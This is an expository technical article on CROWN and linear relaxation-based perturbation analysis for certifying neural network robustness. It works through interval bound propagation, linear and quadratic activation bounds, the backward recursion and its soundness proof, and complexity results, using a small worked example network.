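# CROWN and linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) of neural networks

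## What a certified bound says about a neural network

CROWN is an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's output over a given set of inputs. Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published it in 2018. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) grouped it with several related methods under the name linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. A LiRPA method bounds each nonlinear operation in the network above and below by linear functions, then combines these into linear bounds on the whole network.

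The demand for such bounds came from image classifiers, which can change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples, but a failed search does not show that none exist. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that many defences that had looked effective failed against stronger attacks. A bound that holds for every input in a set can prove that the set contains no adversarial examples. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply the same calculation to neural networks that steer physical systems, where proving stability means showing that an expression stays positive over a region of states.

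### A small network and its margin

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants called biases and, except in the last layer, applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=\max(0,v)$, which keeps positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, including its weighted sum and its activation.

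An appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues contains a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, one output and no biases. Its weight matrices are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Write $z_1,z_2$ for the values in the first hidden layer before the ReLU, and $y_1,y_2$ for those in the second. Then

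$$z_1=2x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=-3x_1+4x_2,$$
$$y_1=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\qquad y_2=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$
$$f(x)=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2).$$

At the input $(0,1)$ the first layer gives $z=(1,4)$, the second gives $y=(-4,6)$, and the output is 6.

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Because both scores are linear in the last hidden layer, subtracting the rival's row of the last weight matrix from the correct class's row gives a network whose single output is the margin. In the example, the 6 at $(0,1)$ means that the correct class scores 6 points higher than its rival. A classifier with ten classes has nine such margins, and the prediction is robust over a set of inputs if all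 nine stay positive throughout the set.

### Distortions, attacks and certificates

The set of inputs is usually a ball around some given input $x_0$,

$$B_p(x_0,\epsilon)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ determines what counts as a small change. With $p=\infty$, each coordinate may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so each pixel in an image may become slightly lighter or darker. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean distance, and with $p=1$, to the sum of the absolute changes. In two dimensions, these balls are a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively.

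The minimum adversarial distortion $r_0$ is the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest input at which the prediction changes. For the example network with $p=\infty$, it can be found by hand. The output falls most when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls by the same amount $r$. Once $r$ exceeds $2/9$, the output along that path is $14-41r$, which reaches zero at $r_0=14/41$, about 0.341. The margin is positive everywhere inside any smaller square around $(0,1)$.

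For a network of realistic size, we can't read $r_0$ off like this, but we can bound it from above and below. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and finding one at distance $r$ shows that $r_0\le r$. In the example, an attack that reaches $(0.5,0.5)$ finds an output of $-6.5$, which shows that $r_0\le 0.5$. A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within some radius, called the method's certified radius, which is therefore a lower bound on $r_0$. A better method can certify a larger radius for the same network and input, so a small certified radius may be due to the method rather than the network.

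Some published robustness scores belong to neither group. CLEVER, for example, uses extreme value theory to estimate a lower bound on the distortion. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, it came close to the true minimum, but the estimate can exceed $r_0$, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

A certificate also covers only one network, one input and one set around that input. It gives no information about a different picture, or about changes, such as a rotation, that move the original picture outside that set.

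### Sound, complete, incomplete

A bound is sound if it holds for every input in the set. If a sound lower bound on the margin is positive, the margin is positive throughout the set and the property holds. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. The network may violate the property somewhere in the set, or the bound may be too far below the true minimum margin to prove the property.

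A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. It is incomplete if its proofs are valid but it may fail to prove a true property. CROWN on its own is incomplete. Its descendant alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, starts from the same kind of bound. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the set into smaller pieces and bounds each one. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Only "falsified" means that the network violates the property, and "not certified" in a table of results normally means "unknown".

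### Interval bound propagation

To bound the output, a verifier first needs to know how far the values inside the network can range. The intermediate bounds of a neuron, also called pre-activation bounds, are two numbers $l$ and $u$ such that the neuron's value before its activation function stays between them for every input in the set. For a ReLU neuron they determine one of three states:

- If $l\ge 0$, the neuron is always on. The ReLU passes the value through unchanged.
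- If $u\le 0$, the neuron is always off, and its output is zero.
- If $l<0<u$, the neuron is unstable: it may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others.

A neuron that is always on or always off over the given set is linear there, so all the difficulty in bounding the network comes from the unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the set and off for others.

The way to get intermediate bounds with the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. IBP tracks two numbers per neuron instead of one, so its computation scales like that of an ordinary evaluation of the network.

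Xu and colleagues do this calculation for the example network on the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2 around $(0,1)$, where $x_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,3]$. The first layer gives $z_1\in[-5,7]$ and $z_2\in[-10,18]$. After the ReLU, these intervals become $[0,7]$ and $[0,18]$. Then $y_1$ is at least $4\cdot 0-2\cdot 18=-36$ and at most $4\cdot 7-2\cdot 0=28$, while $y_2$ lies in $[0,32]$. The output is at least $-2\cdot 28+0=-56$ and at most 32. The table compares these results with the same calculation for radius 0.3.

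| Quantity | Radius 2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $[-5,\,7]$, unstable | $[0.1,\,1.9]$, always on |
| $z_2$ | $[-10,\,18]$, unstable | $[1.9,\,6.1]$, always on |
| $y_1$ | $[-36,\,28]$, unstable | $[-11.8,\,3.8]$, unstable |
| $y_2$ | $[0,\,32]$, always on | $[2.1,\,9.9]$, always on |
| Output according to IBP | $[-56,\,32]$ | $[-5.5,\,9.9]$ |
| True minimum of the output | $-33$ | $1.7$ |

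IBP certifies neither ball. At radius 2 the property is false, because the input $(2,1.5)$ has an output of $-33$. At radius 0.3 the property is true, since the margin never drops below 1.7, but IBP's bounds are too loose to prove it. IBP can certify this network only for radii below $14/65$ (about 0.215), which is less than two thirds of the true limit of 0.341.

The loss arises because IBP treats the neurons of a layer as if they could vary independently. Its upper bound of 28 for $y_1$ at radius 2 requires both $z_1=7$ and $z_2\le 0$, but $z_1$ equals 7 only at the input $(2,3)$, where $z_2$ is 6. The true maximum of $y_1$ is 22. CROWN is used instead of plain intervals because linear functions of the input can retain part of the dependence between neurons.

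### Why not compute the exact answer?

On the ball of radius 0.3, an exact answer is easy to compute because only $y_1$ is unstable. Where $y_1\le 0$, the output equals $x_1+6x_2$, which is at least 3.9 on the whole square. Where $y_1\ge 0$, it equals $-27x_1+14x_2$, which is at least 1.7. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every input in the ball, so the property is proved. At radius 2, three neurons are unstable, which gives up to eight cases. In general, $n$ unstable neurons give up to $2^n$ cases.

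Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a complete verifier that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs with rules for ReLUs. It delays splitting a neuron into its two cases until other repairs fail. Reluplex proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A single query at that size could take hours, according to Weng and colleagues, whose incomplete method handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core.

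The gap has a theoretical explanation. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on the input and output of a ReLU network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time. (A "yes" here means that a violating input exists. Robustness is the "no" answer, which strictly speaking places certification in the mirror class coNP.) The argument translates 3-SAT, the standard problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three true-or-false literals each, into a network. For literals $q_1,q_2,q_3$ with values 0 or 1, the expression

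$$1-\max(0,\,1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up these expressions gives the number of satisfied clauses, so the network can output the total number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution.

The published proof of NP-completeness had gaps in both the hardness and the membership arguments, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 let through every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$, built from two ReLUs, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The original argument for membership in NP used a violating input as a short proof, but did not show that such an input can be written down briefly. The repaired version instead lists which ReLUs are on, and a linear program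 then checks whether a violating input exists for that list. The problem is therefore still NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when that number has a fixed limit.

Weng and colleagues showed that it is also hard to certify a radius guaranteed to be within some factor of the true one. Let $\alpha=r_0/r$, where $r_0$ is the true minimum distortion and $r$ is the radius that a method certifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio $\alpha$ of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ for $\ell_1$ robustness on every network with $n$ neurons (their Theorem 3.1). For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2.

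The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each input coordinate stands for a set, and raising it from 0 to 1 adds one unit of $\ell_1$ distance. The output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover everything, so the smallest distortion corresponds to the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate within this factor. Strictly, $n$ in this proof is the number of elements. The version for real-valued inputs needs additional ReLUs, and counting them would change only the constant in front of the logarithm. The theorem concerns worst-case networks. On small trained networks, the bounds of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two or three of the exact distortions that Reluplex found.

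Their Corollary 3.2 made a stronger claim, which no longer has a proof. It assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{\delta n}$ for some $\delta>0$, and concluded that even an algorithm running in time $2^{o(n^c)}$, for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1, could not reach the ratio in Theorem 3.1. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose running time is, up to a polynomial factor, $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that refuting ETH does not make the statements derived from it false. A weaker assumption, that 3-SAT needs time $2^{n^\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$, is still open and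 would restore a bound of the same form with a smaller exponent. Theorem 3.1 assumes only that P and NP differ, so it is unaffected.

The refutation also doesn't make exact verification faster. The new algorithm applies to satisfiability formulas, and Fortnow points out that it brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating network arithmetic would presumably add too many as well. Even for satisfiability, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store.

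## Bounding each activation between two lines

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so the activation functions are the only obstacle to a linear bound on the output. CROWN encloses each of them between two straight lines. For a neuron with activation function $\sigma$ and intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, require two linear functions such that

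$$h_L(y)\le\sigma(y)\le h_U(y)\quad\text{for every } y\in[l,u],$$

where $y$ is the neuron's value before its activation function. Such a pair is a linear relaxation of the neuron. The lines may cross the curve outside $[l,u]$, because the neuron's value never goes there. A narrower interval allows lines closer to the curve.

A ReLU neuron needs two different lines only if it is unstable, with $l<0<u$.

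### The lines around an unstable ReLU

Over $[l,u]$ the graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from $(l,0)$ to the origin and then rises to $(u,u)$. A line above it must have a height of at least 0 at $l$ and at least $u$ at $u$. The lowest line that satisfies both conditions passes through the two endpoints:

$$h_U(y)=\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

This line is sound because ReLU is convex, and a convex curve never rises above the chord between two of its points. Any other sound upper line is at least as high at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between, so there is no reason to use a different one.

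The lower line can be chosen more freely. Every line $h_L(y)=ay$ with $0\le a\le1$ is sound, because $ay\le y$ when $y\ge0$ and $ay\le0$ when $y<0$. We call $a$ the lower slope.

Lines outside this family offer no advantage. If a sound lower line has a slope between 0 and 1 but misses the origin, it passes below the origin, so shifting it up to the origin improves it. A line steeper than 1 must stay below ReLU at $u$, so it lies below the line $y$ on the whole interval. A falling line must stay below ReLU at $l$, so it lies below the line 0. The same kind of argument works for other functions with a single kink. For the absolute value, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the sound lower lines $ay$ with $a$ between $-1$ and 1.

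### Choosing the lower slope

Weng and colleagues set $a=u/(u-l)$ in Fast-Lin, the method that preceded CROWN. This makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and $u|l|/(u-l)$ below it. Parallel lines save computation because the upper and lower bounds on the network's output then have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants.

Another simple choice is $a=0$, which makes the lower line flat at zero. This is a valid bound because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, but it doesn't reflect how the output changes with the neuron's input.

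Zhang and colleagues let the two lines have different slopes and choose $a$ separately for each neuron. Their criterion is the area between ReLU and the lower line. To the left of zero, the vertical gap is $0-ay=a|y|$, which contributes an area of $al^2/2$. To the right, the gap is $y-ay=(1-a)y$, which contributes $(1-a)u^2/2$. The total is

$$A(a)=\frac{a\,l^2}{2}+\frac{(1-a)\,u^2}{2}=\frac{u^2}{2}+\frac{a\,(l^2-u^2)}{2}.$$

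This expression is linear in $a$, so its minimum over $[0,1]$ lies at an endpoint. If $u>|l|$, the area shrinks as $a$ grows, so the best value is $a=1$. If $u<|l|$, the best value is $a=0$. If the two are equal, every slope gives the same area, and CROWN uses $a=1$. The upper line does not depend on $a$, so this rule, called the adaptive slope, also minimizes the area between the two lines.

For the neuron $z_1$ of the example network on the ball of radius 2, $l=-5$ and $u=7$, so the upper line is $\tfrac{7}{12}(y+5)$. The adaptive slope of the lower line is 1 because 7 is larger than 5.

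| Lower line for $z_1\in[-5,7]$ | Area between ReLU and the line | Largest vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 24.5 | 7, at $y=7$ |
| $a=7/12$ (Fast-Lin) | 17.5 | 2.92, at both ends |
| $a=1$ (adaptive) | 12.5 | 5, at $y=-5$ |

Fast-Lin's slope is the best of the three when judged by the largest gap, which is either $a|l|$, at the left end of the interval, or $(1-a)u$, at the right end. Fast-Lin's slope makes these two gaps equal, which minimizes the larger one. CROWN's slope gives a smaller average error but a larger error at one end.

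The difference in area grows when the interval extends much further to one side of zero than to the other. Fast-Lin's area is always $u|l|/2$, while the adaptive slope's area is half the square of the shorter side. For $y_1$ at radius 0.3, IBP gave the interval $[-11.8,3.8]$, so the adaptive slope is 0 and its area is 7.2, compared with 22.4 for Fast-Lin. In experiments on large networks, Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger with the adaptive slope than with Fast-Lin, in at most about twice the time.

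The rule also follows from geometry. The area under a line over $[l, u]$ equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint $(l+u)/2$, so the lower line with the smallest error is the one that is highest at the midpoint. Among the lines $ay$, that is $y$ if the midpoint is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The lower line that minimizes the area at one neuron does not always give the best bound on the output. Suppose a network's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$, with $z_1\in[-5,7]$. The adaptive slope would give a lower bound of $-5$, while $a=0$ would give the exact answer, 0. The area averages the error over the interval, but the output bound depends on the error at the single input where the final linear function is lowest. In a larger network, that input depends on all the weights and on the slopes chosen for the other neurons. The signs of the weights also determine whether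 the bound uses a neuron's lower line. Alpha-CROWN, a later version of the method, therefore uses gradient-based optimization to adjust the lower slopes and tighten the output bound.

### Chords and tangents for S-shaped functions

Fast-Lin handles only ReLU. Zhang and colleagues extended it to three smooth activation functions: the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-y})$, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the arctangent. All three increase everywhere and are convex for $y<0$ and concave for $y>0$, so the same rules cover them.

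- If $l\ge0$, the curve is concave over the interval. The chord between its endpoints is the lower line, and a tangent at any point $d\in[l,u]$ can be the upper line.
- If $u\le0$, the curve is convex, and the roles are reversed: the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line.
- If $l<0<u$, the chord may cross the curve. CROWN's upper line starts at the left endpoint $(l,\sigma(l))$ and touches the curve at some $d\ge0$. Its lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches the curve at some $d\le0$.

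For the upper line in the last case, the point $d$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d).$$

The left side is the slope of the line from the left endpoint to the point at $d$, and the right side is the slope of the curve there. As a point $t$ moves right along the curve, the slope of the line from the left endpoint to $t$ rises while the curve at $t$ is steeper than the line, and falls afterwards. It therefore peaks at $t=d$. The line with this maximal slope is sound because it stays on or above the curve to the right of $l$. If $d$ lies beyond $u$, the slope is still rising at $u$, so the ordinary chord is already a sound upper line and CROWN uses that.

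The equation has no convenient closed-form solution, but a binary search finds $d$ quickly. At each trial point, the search compares the slope of the curve with the slope of the line from the left endpoint. If the curve is steeper, $d$ lies to the right of the trial point, and otherwise it lies to the left.

For tanh on $[-1,2]$, the first trial point is $t=1$, where the curve has a slope of 0.42 and the line a slope of 0.76, so $d$ is below 1. At 0.5 the slopes are 0.786 and 0.816, so $d$ is below 0.5. At 0.25 they are 0.94 and 0.81, so $d$ is above 0.25. The search converges to $d\approx0.458$, and the upper line has a slope of about 0.816. A similar search for the lower line gives a tangent point of about $-0.770$ and a slope of about 0.582.

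A search that stops early can produce an unsound line, so an implementation has to round $d$ in the right direction. If the line passes through the left endpoint with slope $\sigma'(d)$, as in the formula of Zhang and colleagues, $d$ must err to the left, where the curve is steeper; if the line is the tangent at $d$, it must err to the right. Zhang and colleagues write each line as $\alpha(y+\beta)$, so finding $\beta$ means dividing by $\alpha$, and they recommend calculating the intercept $\alpha\beta$ directly when $\alpha$ is close to zero. When $l=u$, the chord's slope becomes 0/0. *Certified but Private* (2026), which builds cryptographic proofs of CROWN bounds, uses the tangent at $l$ for both lines in that case. The tables in the 2018 paper are a more reliable guide to the rules than the accompanying prose, which has "concave" in place of "convex" and an $h_U$ in place of an $h_L$.

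### Which tangent?

The 2018 rules leave the tangent point open when the interval lies on one side of zero. The midpoint is the best choice by the area criterion, because the area under a line over the interval depends only on its height at the midpoint, and no sound line can be closer to the curve there than the tangent. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses this choice for tanh on intervals where the function is convex, with the chord as the upper bound and the midpoint tangent as the lower bound.

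Intervals that cross zero also allow some choice of bounding line. For tanh on $[-1,2]$, the tangent at any point between about 0.458 and 2 is a sound upper line. CROWN uses the tangent at about 0.458, which is exact at the left end but reaches about 1.69 at $y=2$, where tanh is 0.96. The tangent at 2 is exact there but much too high at the left end.

Which line is better depends on the rest of the network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the network, including nonnegative weights, the best output bounds come from a lower line that meets the curve at $l$ and an upper line that meets it at $u$. With such weights and an increasing activation function, the lower bound on the next layer depends only on the lower line's height at $l$, and the upper bound only on the upper line's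 height at $u$, so the area between the lines has no effect.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from the slope instead of the tangent point. For any slope $m$, they obtain a sound upper line $my+b$ by setting

$$b=\max_{y\in[l,u]}\big(\sigma(y)-my\big),$$

which shifts the line down until it touches the curve. The lower line uses the minimum instead. The maximum lies at an endpoint or where the curve's slope equals $m$. For tanh, that happens at $y=\pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-m}$, so a formula replaces the binary search. They also prove that slopes outside a certain range give lines that are worse throughout the interval. For the upper line in the tanh example, the useful range runs from 0.071 to 0.816. It has the same function as the range from 0 to 1 for the lower slope of a ReLU.

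They tested how well the area criterion works on two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with six layers of 500 neurons. For this test, they tried to certify 100 images against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Choice of lines | Sigmoid network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines from which alpha-CROWN starts | 27 certified | 10 certified |
| Slopes chosen for a small area | 29 certified | 16 certified |
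| The same slopes after optimization for the output | 33 certified | 21 certified |

Reducing the area at each neuron helped, especially for tanh. Optimizing for the output helped further, but those runs took about 5,000 seconds in total for each network, compared with about 200 for the small-area slopes and less than 20 for alpha-CROWN's fixed lines.

### Parabolas instead of lines

Zhang and colleagues also tried a quadratic variant, CROWN-Quad, which adds a term $\eta y^2$ to the bounding functions. A parabola can follow a bend more closely than a line. For an unstable ReLU, one suitable lower parabola is

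$$q(y)=\frac{y\,(y-l)}{u-l},$$

which touches ReLU at $l$, at 0 and at $u$. For $z_1\in[-5,7]$, the area between ReLU and this parabola is 6.5, about half of what the adaptive line leaves. The advantage disappears when the interval is lopsided. For $y_1\in[-11.8,3.8]$, the parabola leaves an area of 18.1, compared with 7.2 for the line.

The difficulty comes afterwards, when the method has to minimize the resulting quadratic function over the input set. In a network with one hidden layer, write $w_i$ for the weight from neuron $i$ to the output. A lower bound on the output adds up terms $w_i\,\eta_i\,y_i^2$, plus linear terms and constants. Each $y_i$ is a linear function of the input $x$, so the quadratic part has the form

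$$x^\top W_1^\top D\,W_1\,x,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $w_i\eta_i$. If all these entries are at least zero, the function is convex and every local minimum is the global one. If some are negative, the function may have several local minima. A descent method can then stop at a value above the true minimum, which would not be a sound lower bound.

The sign of a neuron's weight determines which way its bounding parabola can curve. For a neuron with a positive weight, the lower bound on the output uses the neuron's lower function, which must curve upwards or be straight. For a neuron with a negative weight, it uses the upper function, which must curve downwards or be straight. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a quadratic lower function that curves upwards with a linear upper function. For ReLU, using a straight upper line doesn't loosen the bound, because any function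 that curves downwards and stays above both endpoints also stays above the chord between them. An upper bound on the output swaps the roles of positive and negative weights, but the same combination still works.

They solve the resulting convex problem by projected gradient descent, which takes steps downhill and moves the point back into the input set whenever it leaves. It usually converged within a few iterations. In deeper networks, however, the quadratic expression depends only on the activations two layers before the output. The method then minimizes over numerical bounds on those activations instead of over the inputs, so it loses the dependence on the input that linear functions preserve. On small networks where Reluplex could compute the exact distortion, CROWN-Quad (for networks with two layers of weights) and CROWN with the adaptive slope certified the largest radii among the incomplete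 methods.

### The lines in current tools

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ tool that still uses the adaptive slope by default in CROWN and as the starting point for alpha-CROWN. For the sigmoid, Luna keeps the chords and tangents from 2018 and speeds up the binary search with a precomputed table of function values. It optimizes slopes for ReLU but not for the sigmoid, and its list of supported operations and analyses includes no quadratic bounds.

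In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended alpha-beta-CROWN's optimized lines to multiplication, sine and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in language models. They note that the lines with the smallest gap for a single multiplication need not give the best final bound. However, when the verifier splits a neuron's interval in two, it still chooses the splitting point that minimizes the total area between the lines on the two pieces.

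Bounds can be loose for an activation function that has no linear relaxation of its own. Kern and colleagues tested a convolutional digit classifier with the activation function Mish, $y\tanh(\ln(1+e^y))$. Alpha-CROWN breaks Mish down into elementary operations and relaxes each one separately, which adds an error at every step. Even with optimized slopes, it certified only 6 of 100 images. The shifting method, which encloses the whole function between two lines, certified 66.

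## Carrying linear bounds backward from output to input

The two lines around a neuron bound its output in terms of its input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN's core algorithm, called backward mode, chains these local bounds. It starts from an expression in the network's outputs and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the network's input $x$ is left. The result is a linear function of $x$ that is a lower bound on the original expression throughout the input set.

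### One row for the margin

The calculation starts with a weighted sum of the outputs, $c\,f(x)$, where $c$ is a row of coefficients. If $c$ has a 1 for the correct class, a $-1$ for the rival and zeros elsewhere, this sum is the margin, and multiplying $c$ by the last weight matrix gives the difference between the two classes' rows of that matrix.

A verifier could also subtract an upper bound on the rival's score from a lower bound on the correct class's score. The result is valid but looser than bounding the difference in a single row. Suppose a neuron's output $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and contributes $3r$ to the correct class's score and $2r$ to the rival's. Bounded separately, the first contribution is at least 0 and the second is at most 2, so the lower bound on their difference is $-2$. This combines $r=0$ in one score with $r=1$ in the other, which cannot happen at the same input.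 In a single row, the contribution is $3r-2r=r$, which is at least 0.

The same happens with linear bounds. Take a neuron with weights $p$ for the correct class and $q$ for the rival, with $p\ge q\ge0$. Separate bounds use the lower line $h_L$ for one score and the upper line $h_U$ for the other, while the margin row needs only the lower line:

$$(p-q)\,h_L-(p\,h_L-q\,h_U)=q\,(h_U-h_L)\ge0.$$

The other sign combinations work out similarly, so with one hidden layer the margin row is never looser. An induction over the layers extends this to deeper networks, provided all passes use the same lines and the intermediate bounds come from the same backward procedure.

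Zhang and colleagues define the certified radius through separate bounds and mention the margin row in a footnote as an improvement. In the Fast-Lin algorithm, Weng and colleagues first replace the last weight matrix with this row. With several rival classes, one can stack the rows into a matrix $C$ and propagate them together, as in *Certified but Private*, where the backward pass starts from $C$ times the last weight matrix and $C$ times the last bias vector.

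### The recursion

Consider a network with $m$ layers of weights. Write $v_k$ for the vector of values in layer $k$ before the activation function and $\phi_k$ for the vector after it, so that

$$v_k=W_k\,\phi_{k-1}+b_k,\qquad \phi_k=\sigma(v_k)\ \text{ for } k<m,$$

with $\phi_0=x$ and $f(x)=v_m$. Every hidden neuron has a lower line $s^Lv+t^L$ and an upper line $s^Uv+t^U$, both valid between its intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$. For an unstable ReLU, the lower line has slope $a$ and intercept 0, and the upper line has slope $u/(u-l)$ and intercept $-ul/(u-l)$.

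The algorithm maintains a row of coefficients $g_k$ and a constant $d_k$. They start as

$$g_{m-1}=c\,W_m,\qquad d_{m-1}=c\,b_m,$$

which makes $c\,f(x)=g_{m-1}\phi_{m-1}+d_{m-1}$ an exact equation.

At an activation, the sign of each coefficient determines which line to use. For a lower bound on $3\,\sigma(v)$, we replace $\sigma(v)$ with something smaller, so we need the lower line. For a lower bound on $-3\,\sigma(v)$, we need the upper line, because the expression falls as $\sigma(v)$ rises. Let $s_k$ and $t_k$ contain the slopes and intercepts chosen this way: those of the lower line where the entry of $g_k$ is at least zero, and those of the upper line where it is negative. The step from layer $k$ to layer $k-1$ is then

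$$g_{k-1}=(g_k\odot s_k)\,W_k,$$
$$d_{k-1}=d_k+g_k\,t_k+(g_k\odot s_k)\,b_k,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first formula scales each coefficient by the slope of its line and multiplies the row through the weight matrix. The second collects everything that no longer depends on the input, namely the intercepts and the biases. After the step for $k=1$, the linear lower bound is $g_0x+d_0$.

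An upper bound needs the opposite choice of lines. Equivalently, we can run the same recursion on $-c$ and negate the result.

The algorithm chooses a line for each neuron based on the sign of the neuron's accumulated coefficient, which may differ from the sign of any single weight. A neuron can influence the output along several paths, with positive and negative effects that partly cancel, so the algorithm adds up these effects before choosing the line.

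### Why the bound is sound

The proof is an induction from the output towards the input. The claim is that for every $k$ from $m-1$ down to 0,

$$c\,f(x)\ \ge\ g_k\,\phi_k(x)+d_k\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in the input set.}$$

For $k=m-1$ the two sides are equal. Now suppose the claim holds for some $k\ge1$, and consider neuron $i$ in layer $k$. Its value $v_{k,i}$ lies between its intermediate bounds, so

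$$s^L v_{k,i}+t^L\ \le\ \sigma(v_{k,i})\ \le\ s^U v_{k,i}+t^U.$$

If the coefficient $g_{k,i}$ is at least zero, we multiply the left inequality by it. If it is negative, we multiply the right inequality by it, which reverses the direction. Either way,

$$g_{k,i}\,\sigma(v_{k,i})\ \ge\ g_{k,i}\,(s_{k,i}\,v_{k,i}+t_{k,i}).$$

We add these inequalities over all neurons in the layer and substitute $v_k=W_k\phi_{k-1}+b_k$. The right side becomes $g_{k-1}\phi_{k-1}+d_{k-1}$, which proves the claim for $k-1$. The proof is complete at $k=0$, where $\phi_0=x$.

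*Certified but Private* describes the same argument as alternating between inequalities in a layer's post-activation values and inequalities in its pre-activation values. Going back through an activation can lose precision because it replaces a function with a line, while going back through a linear layer loses none because it only substitutes the layer's equation. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) writes the activation step for ReLU as $w^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\ge w^\top Dv+b'$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes and $b'$ is the collected constant.

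The proof relies only on the lines enclosing the activation function between $l$ and $u$, not on the function's shape. Zhang and colleagues restrict the slopes to nonnegative values to simplify the exposition, but the argument also works for negative slopes. Xu and colleagues prove a version for networks whose layers branch and merge.

*TorchLean* (2026) proves part of this reasoning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library implements IBP and a backward pass, and its file *Soundness of affine relaxations (CROWN / LiRPA)* proves that the upper line for ReLU is valid and that the resulting linear bounds contain the output of any network with two layers of weights, for every input in a given box. The induction above is more general because it covers any number of layers.

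### Intermediate bounds come first

To draw the lines, the algorithm needs lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. It can get them from the same recursion by treating each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network that ends there. For neuron $i$ in layer $k$, the recursion starts from row $i$ of $W_k$. Minimizing the resulting linear function over the input set gives $l$. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) formulates the upper bound as minus the lower bound for the negated row.

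The order of calculation avoids circularity:

1. The first layer's values are exact linear functions of $x$, so their bounds require no lines.
2. The first layer's bounds determine its lines, which are all that a backward pass from the second layer needs.
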